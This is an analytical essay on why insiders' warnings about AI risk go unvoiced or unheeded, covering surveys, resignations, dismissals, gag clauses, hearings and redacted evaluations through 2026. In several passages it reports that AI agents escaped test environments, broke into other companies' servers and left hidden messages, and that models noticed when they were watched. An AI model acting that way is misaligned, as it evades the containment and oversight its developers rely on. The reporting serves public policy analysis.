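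Different explanations fit different delays. Punishment accounts for much of the three weeks that Wuhan's doctors lost. Among American experts, honest disbelief explains the delay through most of January, and for some of them through most of February. Rules and faulty test kits explain why nobody found the virus in Seattle sooner. Fear of seeming alarmist probably did most harm between late January and early March, when many experts thought a severe pandemic was possible but not likely and had to decide how forcefully to say so. That fear is hard to separate from the habit of waiting for proof, and the only direct testimony for it is Gounder's remark, Sandman's inference and a few personal confessions. Shared disbelief among experts needs a different remedy from fear, such as the red teams of outside challengers that the UK Covid-19 Inquiry has proposed.

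To settle the question, researchers would need to select experts without regard to who turned out to be right, such as every member of a government's advisory committees, and compare what each wrote privately with what they said publicly in the same week. If the private estimates of risk were consistently higher, the experts were holding back. If both were low, the experts weren't yet alarmed. If both were high, the failure lay with the officials who heard them. The comparison would work best for the few experts who gave numbers, because "worrying" in an email might mean 5% or 50%.

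Sandman writes that no experts publicly contradicted New York City Mayor Bill de Blasio's reassurances in the weeks before the city's outbreak, and that he can't say whether any warned the mayor in private.

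## Who speaks about AI risk and what it costs them

In AI, we can partly compare what experts think with what they say publicly, because thousands of researchers have answered surveys and several insiders have described how their colleagues talk at work. The people who warn publicly are an unusual group, mostly famous, senior or leaving their jobs. Those who state a probability of disaster usually give a higher one than the typical researcher.

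### How the subject became respectable

Existential risk from AI is the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Many machine learning researchers long treated it as science fiction. In 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese company Baidu, compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

In 2022, people who took AI risk seriously argued online about why so few researchers discussed it. Some blamed embarrassment, saying that researchers who became worried rarely told their colleagues, who might find the subject weird or take it as an attack on their field. They also said that many researchers spoke only of vague or distant effects because they wanted to sound serious while making their work sound important.

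Others thought most researchers had no concerns to hide, because they had never looked closely at the case for worrying. A survey of 111 AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), gives this explanation some support. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would seek some of the same things, such as resources. The experts least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned. Their unfamiliarity may explain their lack of concern, or people who were already worried may have been more likely to read about the subject.

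Two events in May 2023 made AI risk easier to talk about. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google and said he wanted to discuss AI's dangers without considering how this affected the company. He added that Google had acted very responsibly. Four weeks later the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of people signed it, including Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

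A joint statement lets people avoid speaking first, which is the hardest step in the threshold model. This one was so short that people who put the risk at 1% and at 50% could both sign it, so a signature revealed little about how worried the signer was. It is also weak evidence of the penalties an ordinary employee would face for speaking, because Hinton was 75 and didn't need another job, and few of the executives answered to a boss.

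### Exit terms and dismissals at OpenAI

Daniel Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in April 2024 and refused to sign a non-disparagement clause, a contract term that would have forbidden him to criticise the company. OpenAI asked departing staff to sign the clause, and those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo expected to lose his, which he said made up about 85% of his family's wealth.

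After Vox published the terms that May, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had never taken back anyone's vested shares. He said he had not known about the provision and was embarrassed by it. OpenAI then released most former employees from the clause.

Kokotajlo kept his shares, so a count of actual penalties would not include his case. But he expected to lose them when he refused to sign, and others presumably signed because they expected the same. The agreement also forbade signers to mention the clause, so outsiders couldn't tell a contented former employee from one who had signed. In August, Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that there had also been a "chilling effect" at OpenAI on publishing research about the risks of AGI. The company did not respond.

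In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, a vice-president for product policy, who had opposed a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT. The Wall Street Journal reported that the company accused her of discriminating against a male colleague. She called the accusation absolutely false. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised. Her objection concerned sexual content, so the case is at most indirect evidence about penalties for warning of catastrophe.

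In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate. By 1 October OpenAI had dismissed three of its safety staff, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact, according to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, and Balesni had also worked on OpenAI's investigation.

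The three gave different accounts of why OpenAI dismissed them. Korbak said the company told him, though not in writing, that it was because of how he had communicated with METR, which was part of his job. Wang said the company cited her access to an executive's email. She said it had given her the access for recruiting and she had asked for it to be removed. Balesni believed the company had dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. In a joint letter on 8 October, the three denied leaking to the press concerns about OpenAI's ability to monitor its latest model, and wrote that talk about the dismissals was making colleagues "afraid to speak".

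OpenAI responded that the three researchers had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a statement quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), it said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but gave no details.

Outsiders can't tell who is right. It would help to know whether other employees broke the same rules and kept their jobs. The effect on colleagues depends on what they believe, however, and a vague reason may frighten more people than a precise one. If OpenAI had said that someone sent METR a particular kind of file, staff would know not to send such files. Since it mentioned only sensitive information, a cautious employee might avoid outside evaluators altogether. Wang thought her colleagues would conclude that "you could be next,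 without being told why". OpenAI may have said so little for legal reasons or to protect the privacy of the people involved.

### The clause that Google says it does not apply

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, faced its own dispute over what staff may say. In July 2026 Alex Turner, a researcher there, published *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, an account of how he had opposed Google's AI deal with the Pentagon from the inside. In October, two more researchers resigned over military work. According to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026), the resignations prompted British colleagues to check their contracts, where they found a clause that barred them from criticising the company for life.

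Dozens of employees joined a discussion group about the clause, and some compared it to George Orwell's *1984*. One told The Washington Post that, even if the clause was unenforceable, "the reason is to basically intimidate people" (Wilkins, *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*, 2026). Google responded that it doesn't enforce the clause against former employees and that new staff now get different contracts (Radar Digital, *Google DeepMind*, 2026). Existing contracts have not changed.

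A clause can keep employees quiet even if the company never uses it. Suppose a lawsuit would be a loss of 100 to an employee, on the earlier scale where a true warning is worth 20 to the public, and the employee thinks there is a 5% chance of one. This has the same effect as a guaranteed penalty of 5. A conscientious person would then speak only if they thought the probability of disaster was at least 29%, up from 5%. If Google's assurance reduces the perceived chance of a lawsuit to 1%, that threshold falls to about 10%. Deleting the clause would bring it back to 5%. The staff still bound by it have been there longest and probably know the most.

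In his essay, Turner also complains about people who kept quiet though no contract required it. In one heading he calls a conference's organisers the "International Association of Silence on the Ethics of AI", and in an appendix he considers the reply that the leading scientists he criticises were saving their political capital. Advisers in Morris's model withhold unwelcome opinions for the same reason.

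### The resignations of September 2026

Coxon posted his resignation from Anthropic on 8 September, after three years working on the first stage of training new models, at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He wrote that those who build AI sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Huamani (2026), in *‘Gambling with our lives’*, reported that neither company immediately commented.

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on making AI act as people intend, replied within hours that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, and published a plan to keep building. In *I Agree With Jacob*, the blogger paddo (2026) concluded that the disagreement had never been about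 the facts.

Josh Engels and Bilal Chughtai, who both worked on AGI safety at Google DeepMind, announced within a week of Coxon's posts that they were leaving. Chughtai said that humanity might be running out of time to avoid catastrophe. Engels thought there was a real chance of serious harm within five years. He turned down offers from Anthropic and OpenAI and joined METR instead, as Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'AI Has The Potential To Kill Us All'*.

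David Robinson, who led the writing of safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, left in late September, according to a company spokesperson quoted in Yicai's *OpenAI安全系统团队负责人辞职* (2026). On 3 October he wrote in The Atlantic that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough" (quoted in The News International, *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, 2026). He argued that releasing products and then fixing the problems "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures were growing as systems became more capable. OpenAI said it kept strengthening its safety practices. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) notes that TechCrunch, which covered the essay, reported no connection with the three dismissals.

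These departures could be a cascade, in which each person found it easier to speak because someone else had, or they could be separate responses to the same new evidence. The decisions to leave fit the second explanation better. Engels said he had left three weeks before his post, which puts his departure about two weeks before Coxon's resignation. Coxon, Chughtai and Robinson all mentioned the Hugging Face breach, and Engels referred to models hacking into companies. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) quotes a source who said in August that the breach had started a wider change in thinking at AI companies.

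The decisions to speak publicly look more like a cascade. Engels said nothing on X about his reasons until Coxon had shown how large the audience was. Coxon's posts directly prompted Hubinger's reply, and another Anthropic employee also agreed publicly. By paddo's count, Coxon's thread had 169 million views by 13 September, 28 times as many as safety researcher Jan Leike's post criticising OpenAI when he left in 2024.

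New evidence can also restart a stalled cascade. In the example of the ten engineers, one would speak alone, while each of the others was waiting for at least two people to speak first. If a crack in the dam makes each of them willing to speak with one fewer companion, all ten speak. Without the engineer who would speak alone, the others would stay silent even after the crack. Yet if asked why they spoke, all ten would cite the crack.

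Besides changing estimates of danger, the breach may have made a warning more likely to achieve something, which matters to anyone who expects to be penalized for giving one. Coxon wrote that "warning shots" like the breach had made it more viable for American companies to agree to slow down.

An earlier group of resignations is harder to explain by a single cause. At least four prominent people left OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI within about a week in February 2026 (Tech Brew, 2026). Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) linked the latest warnings to evidence that new models could build complex products and then improve them unaided. But Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over advertisements in ChatGPT, and Mrinank Sharma, who planned to study poetry, left Anthropic citing "interconnected crises" that went beyond AI. Reporters may have presented several unrelated decisions as a single trend.

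### Opinions and particulars

People at these companies seem to face little penalty for saying that AI might kill everyone. Hubinger kept his job after his post put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%, though some outsiders treated the post as a communications gaffe or as marketing. In the same week, OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano to its board and safety committee. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* quotes him predicting that humans would permanently lose control of superintelligence built without better safeguards, in which case "most people could die".

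Sharing specifics seems to be riskier than giving a general warning. OpenAI says the three dismissals concerned sensitive information. A handful of cases can't establish a rule, and companies have legitimate secrets, including some that would help thieves or competitors. But officials probably need the specifics more. They can read in a newspaper that insiders fear extinction, but they may learn only from an insider that a model failed a certain test. If penalties fall mainly on specific disclosures, officials could hear plenty of alarm and still miss the facts they need to judge it.

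### What researchers answer in surveys

Surveys reach people who would never publish a resignation letter. In the largest so far, *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) asked more than 4,000 AI researchers what one thing worried them most. Only 3% named an existential risk. O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that a few powerful voices dominate the public debate and that researchers' worries are much closer to the public's.

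In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam describes how the team sorted 3,718 written answers by hand. Malicious use came up most often (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%) and misinformation (8.8%). Hype (5.1%) also ranked above existential risk (3.4%). The share naming existential risk was similar in universities and industry.

The 3.4% depends partly on how the coders divided the topics. They counted alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified safety fears (1.6%) and disempowerment (1.0%) as separate topics. The percentages for all topics add up to about 137%, so some answers must have been counted under more than one. The share of researchers who named at least one of these five worries is therefore between 4% and 12%. The team was already coding the answers in the summer of 2025, a year before the Hugging Face breach, so the survey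 can't show how researchers have reacted to it.

A person's top worry also doesn't show how likely they think other risks are. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance of extinction this century, and is certain that AI is already spreading false news, may well name false news as their top worry. If all researchers thought this way, none would name extinction, even though they all gave it a probability far higher than the risk of collapse anyone would accept for a bridge. In the survey of 111 experts, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, which is compatible with hardly any of them ranking such risks first.

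The AI Impacts survey, which Dietterich refused to answer, asked researchers directly for probabilities in 2023. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), which covers 2,778 researchers, the median estimate of the probability that AI would cause extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment was 5%, and the average was 16.2%. Such a gap could arise if, for example, 80 of every 100 researchers answered 5% and the other 20 answered 61%, so one might expect to find a small group that puts the risk of extinction first.

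The estimates are not very firm. Other respondents estimated the probability that humans' inability to control AI would cause an outcome as bad as extinction. This is only one way AI could cause such an outcome, so the probability should be no higher, but their median was higher, at 10%. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome this bad.

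People who chose to attend an event on the subject gave much higher figures. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that attendees at a Harvard University talk gave an average answer of 50.5% to an adapted version of the first question before the talk began. Small changes to the question and two years of progress in AI may explain some of the gap, but an official who held an open meeting would probably attract a similar crowd.

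| Who answered | What they were asked | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | Probability of extinction or similar disempowerment | Median 5%, average 16.2% | *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* |
| Audience at a Harvard event | Nearly the same question | Median between 40% and 60%, average 50.5% | *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* |
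| 111 AI experts | Whether technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 78% agreed | *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* |
| 3,718 AI researchers, by summer 2025 | What worries them most | 3.4% existential risk | Karanam |

The people who speak publicly give higher figures than the typical researcher. Hinton has said 10% to 20%, Elon Musk up to 20%, and Amodei 25%, the figure Moreno complained about. A penalty for speaking could produce this pattern, as could rewards for alarm. If the 100 imaginary researchers each follow the earlier rule, the 80 who answered 5% are right at the threshold for speaking when there is no penalty. A penalty of 1 raises the threshold to about 10%, so those 80 keep quiet and officials hear only from the 20 who said 61%.

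A mild penalty could therefore lead the official to think experts are more alarmed than they are, while hiding how many are moderately worried. Someone who thinks a 5% chance of extinction is intolerable would care more about the missing 80 than about the exaggeration.

### What insiders say their colleagues think

Coxon also wrote in his thread that many executives and senior researchers choose their words "to sound sensible" in the press, but that he had heard the same people express fear privately. That would be a mild form of preference falsification. This is the testimony of one former employee, who gave no names, but Hubinger's reply gives it some support. A second Anthropic researcher, Sam Marks, said that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", according to Fortune (2026).

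Other employees have the opposite impression of their leaders. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates, who said many employees no longer believed the most powerful unreleased models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be solved, and others wanted to stop training new models. Several employees thought executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

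OpenAI responded that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company.

Both impressions can be honest. If executives speak more calmly than they feel, as Coxon claims, junior staff who know them mainly from speeches and interviews will think them complacent. That would be pluralistic ignorance between ranks. Alternatively, executives may share the fear but draw a different conclusion from it. The New Voice of Ukraine's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful* (2026) describes researchers and management as split over how fast to develop AI and whether humans can keep control. Coxon wrote that Anthropic's staff understand the stakes but believe nobody else will act responsibly, so they must get there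 first.

Mills's report is newer than any of the surveys, and its sources are closer to the most capable models. But it can't show how common worry is at the two companies, because two dozen sources are a tiny share of their thousands of employees, and worried people have more reason to talk to a reporter about safety. The sources' anonymity suggests that at least some of them expected to be penalized for speaking openly.

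### Who is missing

Most of the people in these accounts could risk speaking. Engels had other offers, and Coxon and Chughtai had skills that many employers want. Some current staff have spoken too. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, said publicly in September that models were getting better at noticing when people were watching them. Employees of OpenAI and Anthropic have also attached statements to the Pacing the Frontier petition. But Hubinger runs a team, so a junior employee who read his post could not assume the company would tolerate the same words from them.

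Immigrants may have more to lose by speaking out. An American H-1B visa ties a worker's right to stay to an employer, and a worker who loses the job usually has at most 60 days to find another sponsor, change status or leave. None of the surveys or news reports above compares visa holders with other staff. The nearest evidence is the finding that immigration enforcement made Hispanic workers less willing to complain about working conditions, but those workers had very different jobs.

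Savings matter for a similar reason. Kokotajlo was willing to risk most of his family's wealth, but few people would be. Anthropic's stock market listing could make it easier for employees who can sell their shares to resign, but it could also give those still waiting for their shares a reason to stay and to avoid frightening investors.

Each resignation also changes the mix of opinions inside a company. Suppose a safety team has 30 members, 20 of them very worried, and 10 of the worried members leave to warn the public. The share of very worried people on the team falls from 67% to 50%, though nobody has changed their mind. As with the risk managers Rajan met, even an anonymous survey would show a calmer team than before.

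Staff who think the danger is small are also nearly absent from these accounts. Employees who find talk of extinction silly have little reason to resign over it, and reporters have little reason to write about contented employees. Some may also keep quiet because their colleagues are worried. None of the surveys described here sampled the leading companies' staff as a group, so nobody can say whether the "many" employees in Mills's report are a tenth of the workforce or most of it.

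## What policymakers hear about AI risk

Officials have no survey of what staff at the leading AI companies think, so their understanding depends on who reaches them. They hear from witnesses at hearings, company executives, lobbyists, advisers, testing institutes, campaigners and journalists. Each route favours some speakers over others, and several let a company decide which facts officials hear.

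### Who testifies at a hearing

Hearings at least show the public who is speaking. On 5 October 2026, four weeks after Jacob Coxon announced that he was leaving Anthropic, New York City Council questioned AI companies and their critics. The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) lists Coxon, Alex Turner and Daniel Kokotajlo, all former insiders, among the expected witnesses. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta each sent a representative, but only Meta had agreed to do so before Council Speaker Julie Menin's office threatened subpoenas. SpaceX's AI unit received a subpoena and still seemed unlikely to send anyone, according to *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight* (Chen, 2026).

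Three of these seven witnesses had already left their companies, and employers had picked the other four, so none was a current employee speaking independently. Menin did encourage such employees to come forward, confidentially if they wished.

ABC News' *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026) reports that Coxon told the New York City Council it was "more likely than not" that humanity would lose control of AI. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or a similar disaster was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. Council members who took Coxon for a typical researcher would probably have overestimated how worried the field is.

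Menin asked the companies to put a number on the worst case. Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI answered that it didn't matter whether the chance was 1%, 10% or 20%, because none of these was "remotely acceptable". Menin called this "flippant at best". Dwyer's point holds if the harm is large enough. With the earlier values, 20 for averting a real danger and 1 for a needless precaution, acting makes sense at 10% but not at 1%. If averting the danger is worth 1,000, acting makes sense above about 0.1%. But officials who must divide a budget among several dangers still need an estimate of the probability.

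Many more people spoke than the news coverage suggests. In just over ten hours, BetaNYC's *NYC Council hearing transcripts* (2026) counts 106 speakers, including BetaNYC's director, with an average of less than six minutes each. The privacy group EPIC (2026) used its time to press the Council on harms that AI is already doing to New Yorkers.

Business groups objected in writing to the ten bills before the Council. The US Chamber of Commerce argued in *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals* (Tomkowitz, 2026) that the bills' broad definitions could cover ordinary customer service software, and that a recent state law might make the bills unnecessary. The Chamber's members would have to comply with the bills, so it had a reason to stress the burden.

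### Briefings, lobbyists and advisers

Company executives usually talk to officials in private. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reports that on 15 September House Speaker Mike Johnson said he and President Trump were "summoning" AI leaders to the White House. Later that month Trump signed an agreement on voluntary steps that, according to ABC News, largely lets the companies police themselves. Executives know more than almost anyone about what their models can do, but they also have the most to lose from strict rules.

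American lobbyists must report who pays them, how much, and which subjects they raised, but not what they said. These reports can therefore show that AI companies have more access than their critics, but not whether their lobbyists emphasize or downplay the danger.

Lobbyists can also learn about legislation early. In mid-September, before senators had published their main AI bill, an aide and a lobbyist told journalists about an idea under debate, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). The idea was to let the commerce secretary demand proof that AI developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm.

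Thomas Massie, a Republican congressman, went further and accused technology executives of writing the laws that govern them and funding the politicians who pass those laws. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) notes that he is leaving Congress. Like the researchers who resigned, he could say this at little risk to his job.

Governments also rely on advisers, whom AI companies want to hire. In September, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee (2026), complained in a letter that Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, had taken a lobbying role at Anthropic. Clifford planned to keep chairing ARIA, a public body that funds research, much of it on AI. Onwurah worried about conflicts of interest and leaks of valuable information. Advisers who hope for such a job may also soften what they tell ministers,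 though nothing in her letter suggests that Clifford did.

Testing institutes could avoid this problem because they examine the models themselves, but a company can decline to take part. Anthropic did not submit its latest model to a leading British safety institute, according to *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026). Officials who read only the institute's published results learn nothing about models it didn't receive.

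### How Congress responded in September 2026

Coxon's posts drew more than 100 million views, so his warning probably reached more people than it would have at a hearing. Reuters' *'AI could kill all humans'* (2026) reports that Congress reacted more broadly than it had to earlier warnings from AI company staff, and that those reacting included members who rarely speak forcefully on AI.

*Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reported that dozens of members had called for urgent action within three days. Most were Democrats, but a few were Republicans, including Anna Paulina Luna, who wanted a special session of Congress on AI.

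One senior Democrat, who leads the party's side on a committee, disagreed with Coxon and told Solender that people who make such "extreme predictions" usually make themselves less believable. This is stigma on the listener's part, since the size of the prediction counted against the person making it. The lawmaker would only speak anonymously, however, which suggests that Democrats who doubted the warnings also expected to be penalized for saying so.

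Members already had several bills to promote, and announced more.

| Sponsors | What the bill would do |
|---|---|
| Ted Lieu (Democrat) and Nathaniel Moran (Republican) | Require a "kill switch" in powerful models and let the government order shutdowns |
| Josh Hawley (Republican) and Richard Blumenthal (Democrat) | Set up an Energy Department programme to test advanced AI |
| Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Make large developers publish safety frameworks, and override state laws on AI development for three years |
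| Ted Cruz and John Thune (Republicans) and Amy Klobuchar (Democrat) | Unpublished in mid-September; reportedly, let regulators demand safety tests and block dangerous models |
| Bernie Sanders (independent) and Greg Casar (Democrat) | Pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence |

The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credits the posts with bringing Cruz, Thune and Klobuchar together on one bill. But Thune had told Reuters in late July that he had been working on the bill "for quite a while", and Roll Call reports that it builds on one he and Klobuchar got through committee in the previous Congress. The posts probably brought the bill more attention and may have sped it up.

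The attention did not produce a law. The House had only four working days left before a six-week recess for the midterm elections, and Johnson planned no broad AI bill. Hawley and Blumenthal asked congressional leaders for a vote on their own AI bill (Solender 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). On 29 September Cruz and Klobuchar said that no committee would act before the election. Cruz told Everett and Gold (2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*) that he was "frustrated by that". Democrats followed in the autumn with two more proposals, on developers' liability and on catastrophic risk (Law360, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*).

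By early December, members of Congress were looking ahead to January, when Democrats will take control of both chambers. Moran and two Democrats were launching a House caucus on AI safety, and Senator Elissa Slotkin wanted a joint committee like the one that oversaw atomic energy from 1946. Newsweek reports that Sanders told CNN his colleagues were "beginning to wake up".

### What officials had not been told

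Legislators were also complaining that they lacked facts, and had been since before Coxon resigned. In July, OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their AI agents had escaped from test environments and broken into other companies' systems. On 10 August, House Democrats sent letters to OpenAI, with 29 signatures, and Anthropic, with 22, asking how the agents had escaped and what the companies had changed since. Stanciuc (2026), in *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic*, writes that the companies had been reluctant to volunteer such detail.

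Blumenthal (2026) was more specific, writing to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 9 September that the incident was larger "than previously disclosed". Outside researchers had found thousands of messages that the agents had apparently left on a public website over several weeks. He cited press reports that OpenAI had let its outside auditors see data from only one week. He also quoted an OpenAI employee who had told *Time* that "related incidents have been happening for a while", and asked for a full list of them.

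The letter also made the case for Blumenthal's own bill, which would require independent audits. But its questions show that a senator who had worked on AI for years did not know how many incidents there had been. In Britain, Onwurah asked the government what reporting requirements applied to such incidents. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026) lists possible questions for the companies, including whether they would accept mandatory reporting of serious incidents.

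Menin said whistleblowers were "why the world learned of the potential dangers of AI" (Chen). That is only partly true of these incidents. OpenAI announced that its models were responsible for the Hugging Face breach, and outsiders discovered the messages on the website. Protecting employees from ridicule would not obviously have revealed either fact sooner, though someone at OpenAI could have told an official about the earlier incidents.

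### What Anthropic kept out of METR's assessment

The clearest case of information that officials know they are missing is how much AI speeds up AI companies' own research, and it doesn't involve anyone's reputation. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic gave METR access to internal data so that METR could judge the speed-up at the company. A large speed-up would leave governments less time to respond to each new model.

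METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR estimated, with substantial uncertainty, that AI was responsible for most of the increase. But Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The report quotes Anthropic as saying the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

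This is a case of confidentiality, which works differently from stigma. Nobody mocked METR, and Anthropic broadly agreed with its conclusions. A stigmatized fact can get through if a respected person delivers it, but Anthropic would presumably have removed the same evidence whoever had written the report and however calmly they had written it. Protecting or praising people who give warnings would therefore not have restored any of the missing evidence.

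A redaction also shows readers that something has been left out. METR had negotiated the right to say whether its findings depended on redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Officials could therefore ask for what was missing, and Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee, did so on 27 November. By contrast, nobody could have asked about the messages on the website until outsiders found them.

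On 4 December White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in Britain and Ireland, refused to give the committee the full report. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that the company was still assessing. Byrne (2026) replied the same day, asking for the report in confidence by 11 December. Byrne said the refusal added to fears that the companies put competition ahead of public safety. If Anthropic's only concern is that rivals will read the evidence, showing it privately to a few members of Parliament would largely resolve it, apart from the risk of a leak.

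Officials may also misjudge a risk when a company publishes a simplified version of its own estimate. In August, Anthropic stated in its public risk report that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, a consultant's article (Brinsa, 2026), compares this with the private version that METR read. The central estimate in that version was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

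The public sentence matched the central estimate, but a minister who read it could easily have imagined a factor of 1.3. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models in July was low, but METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

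### Whether officials already hear enough

A rival view is that officials have had plenty of warning and don't act on it. In 2023, Altman asked senators for regulation, and the heads of three leading companies signed the statement on extinction. Senator Chuck Schumer then held private forums on AI that more than 60 senators attended. The forums produced a framework but no law, and The News International reports that over 150 AI bills failed in a single recent Congress.

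The response in 2026 partly supports this view. Trump called the idea that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", and Johnson said such concerns were overstated, so both had heard the warning and rejected it. A week after Coxon's posts, Republican senators did not discuss AI regulation in depth at their regular policy lunch, according to several of them (Roll Call). Public opposition was not preventing action, since 91% of Americans in a Quinnipiac poll wanted safety guardrails for AI (Newsweek).

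But an official who doesn't act may still believe the warning. Johnson said he opposed a moratorium because America would "lose our edge to China". Suppose an official agrees that averting a disaster would do 20 units of good, but thinks a needless slowdown would do 20 units of harm instead of 1. Acting then makes sense only if the chance of disaster is at least 50%, rather than about 5%. That official could accept the typical researcher's estimate and still vote against a pause, and more warnings of the same kind wouldn't change that vote.

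The rival view is weaker on specific facts. In 2023 officials heard forecasts, which they could weigh as well as anyone else. In 2026 the disputes were about how many incidents had occurred, what the auditors had seen and how fast AI was speeding up research, and officials depended on the companies for this information. Facts do seem to have had some effect. The August letters followed the companies' disclosures and came a month before Coxon's posts. Hawley and Blumenthal wrote in September that the incidents had "removed lingering doubts" about what AI agents could do, although they had already written their bill.

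### Where AI warnings get lost

A warning can fail because nobody voices it, because someone holds it back before it reaches officials, or because officials hear it and don't act. For AI, there is documentary evidence of the last two. The redactions and White's letter show a company holding back evidence, and the stalled Senate talks and Johnson's statements show officials hearing warnings without acting on them.

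The evidence that some people never voice their warnings is thinner. It consists mainly of anonymous remarks to reporters, Coxon's account of what executives say in private, and the three dismissed OpenAI researchers' claim that colleagues were afraid to speak. This suggests that some people stay silent but doesn't show how many, because they write no letters that could be counted.

Warnings can be lost at several stages, and fixing the stage that loses the largest share would help most. Suppose insiders learn 100 things on which officials should act. They voice 50, their companies pass 10 of those on to officials, and officials act on one. If everyone spoke up and the other rates stayed the same, officials would act on two. If instead the companies passed on everything they were told, officials would act on five. If instead officials acted on everything they heard, they would act on ten.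 These rates are invented, but they show why ending ridicule might achieve little by itself.

The stages also affect one another. In this example, an insider's warning has a 2% chance of leading to action. At those odds, a personal penalty of 0.4 on the earlier scale, less than a tenth of the penalty of 5 used before, would silence everyone who was less than certain of the danger. Insiders who watched Congress go into recess in September could therefore have fallen silent over a penalty they would otherwise have ignored.

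## Legal protection, contracts and rewards for insiders who warn

Lawmakers can forbid the penalties that employers impose, such as dismissal or the loss of shares. But most whistleblower laws protect only people who report illegal acts, and much of what AI researchers fear is legal. An engineer who reports that a new model might escape human control may not be able to point to a law the company has broken, as they could if it had lied to its investors.

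Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, use the Hugging Face breach as an example. It is unclear whether any law would have protected an OpenAI employee who had foreseen the breach and warned a government body. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers warnings of danger, but only from government employees. Most protections for private-sector staff concern particular kinds of wrongdoing, and Congress often wrote them after a scandal, such as the collapse of the energy company Enron.

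### What insiders asked for in 2024

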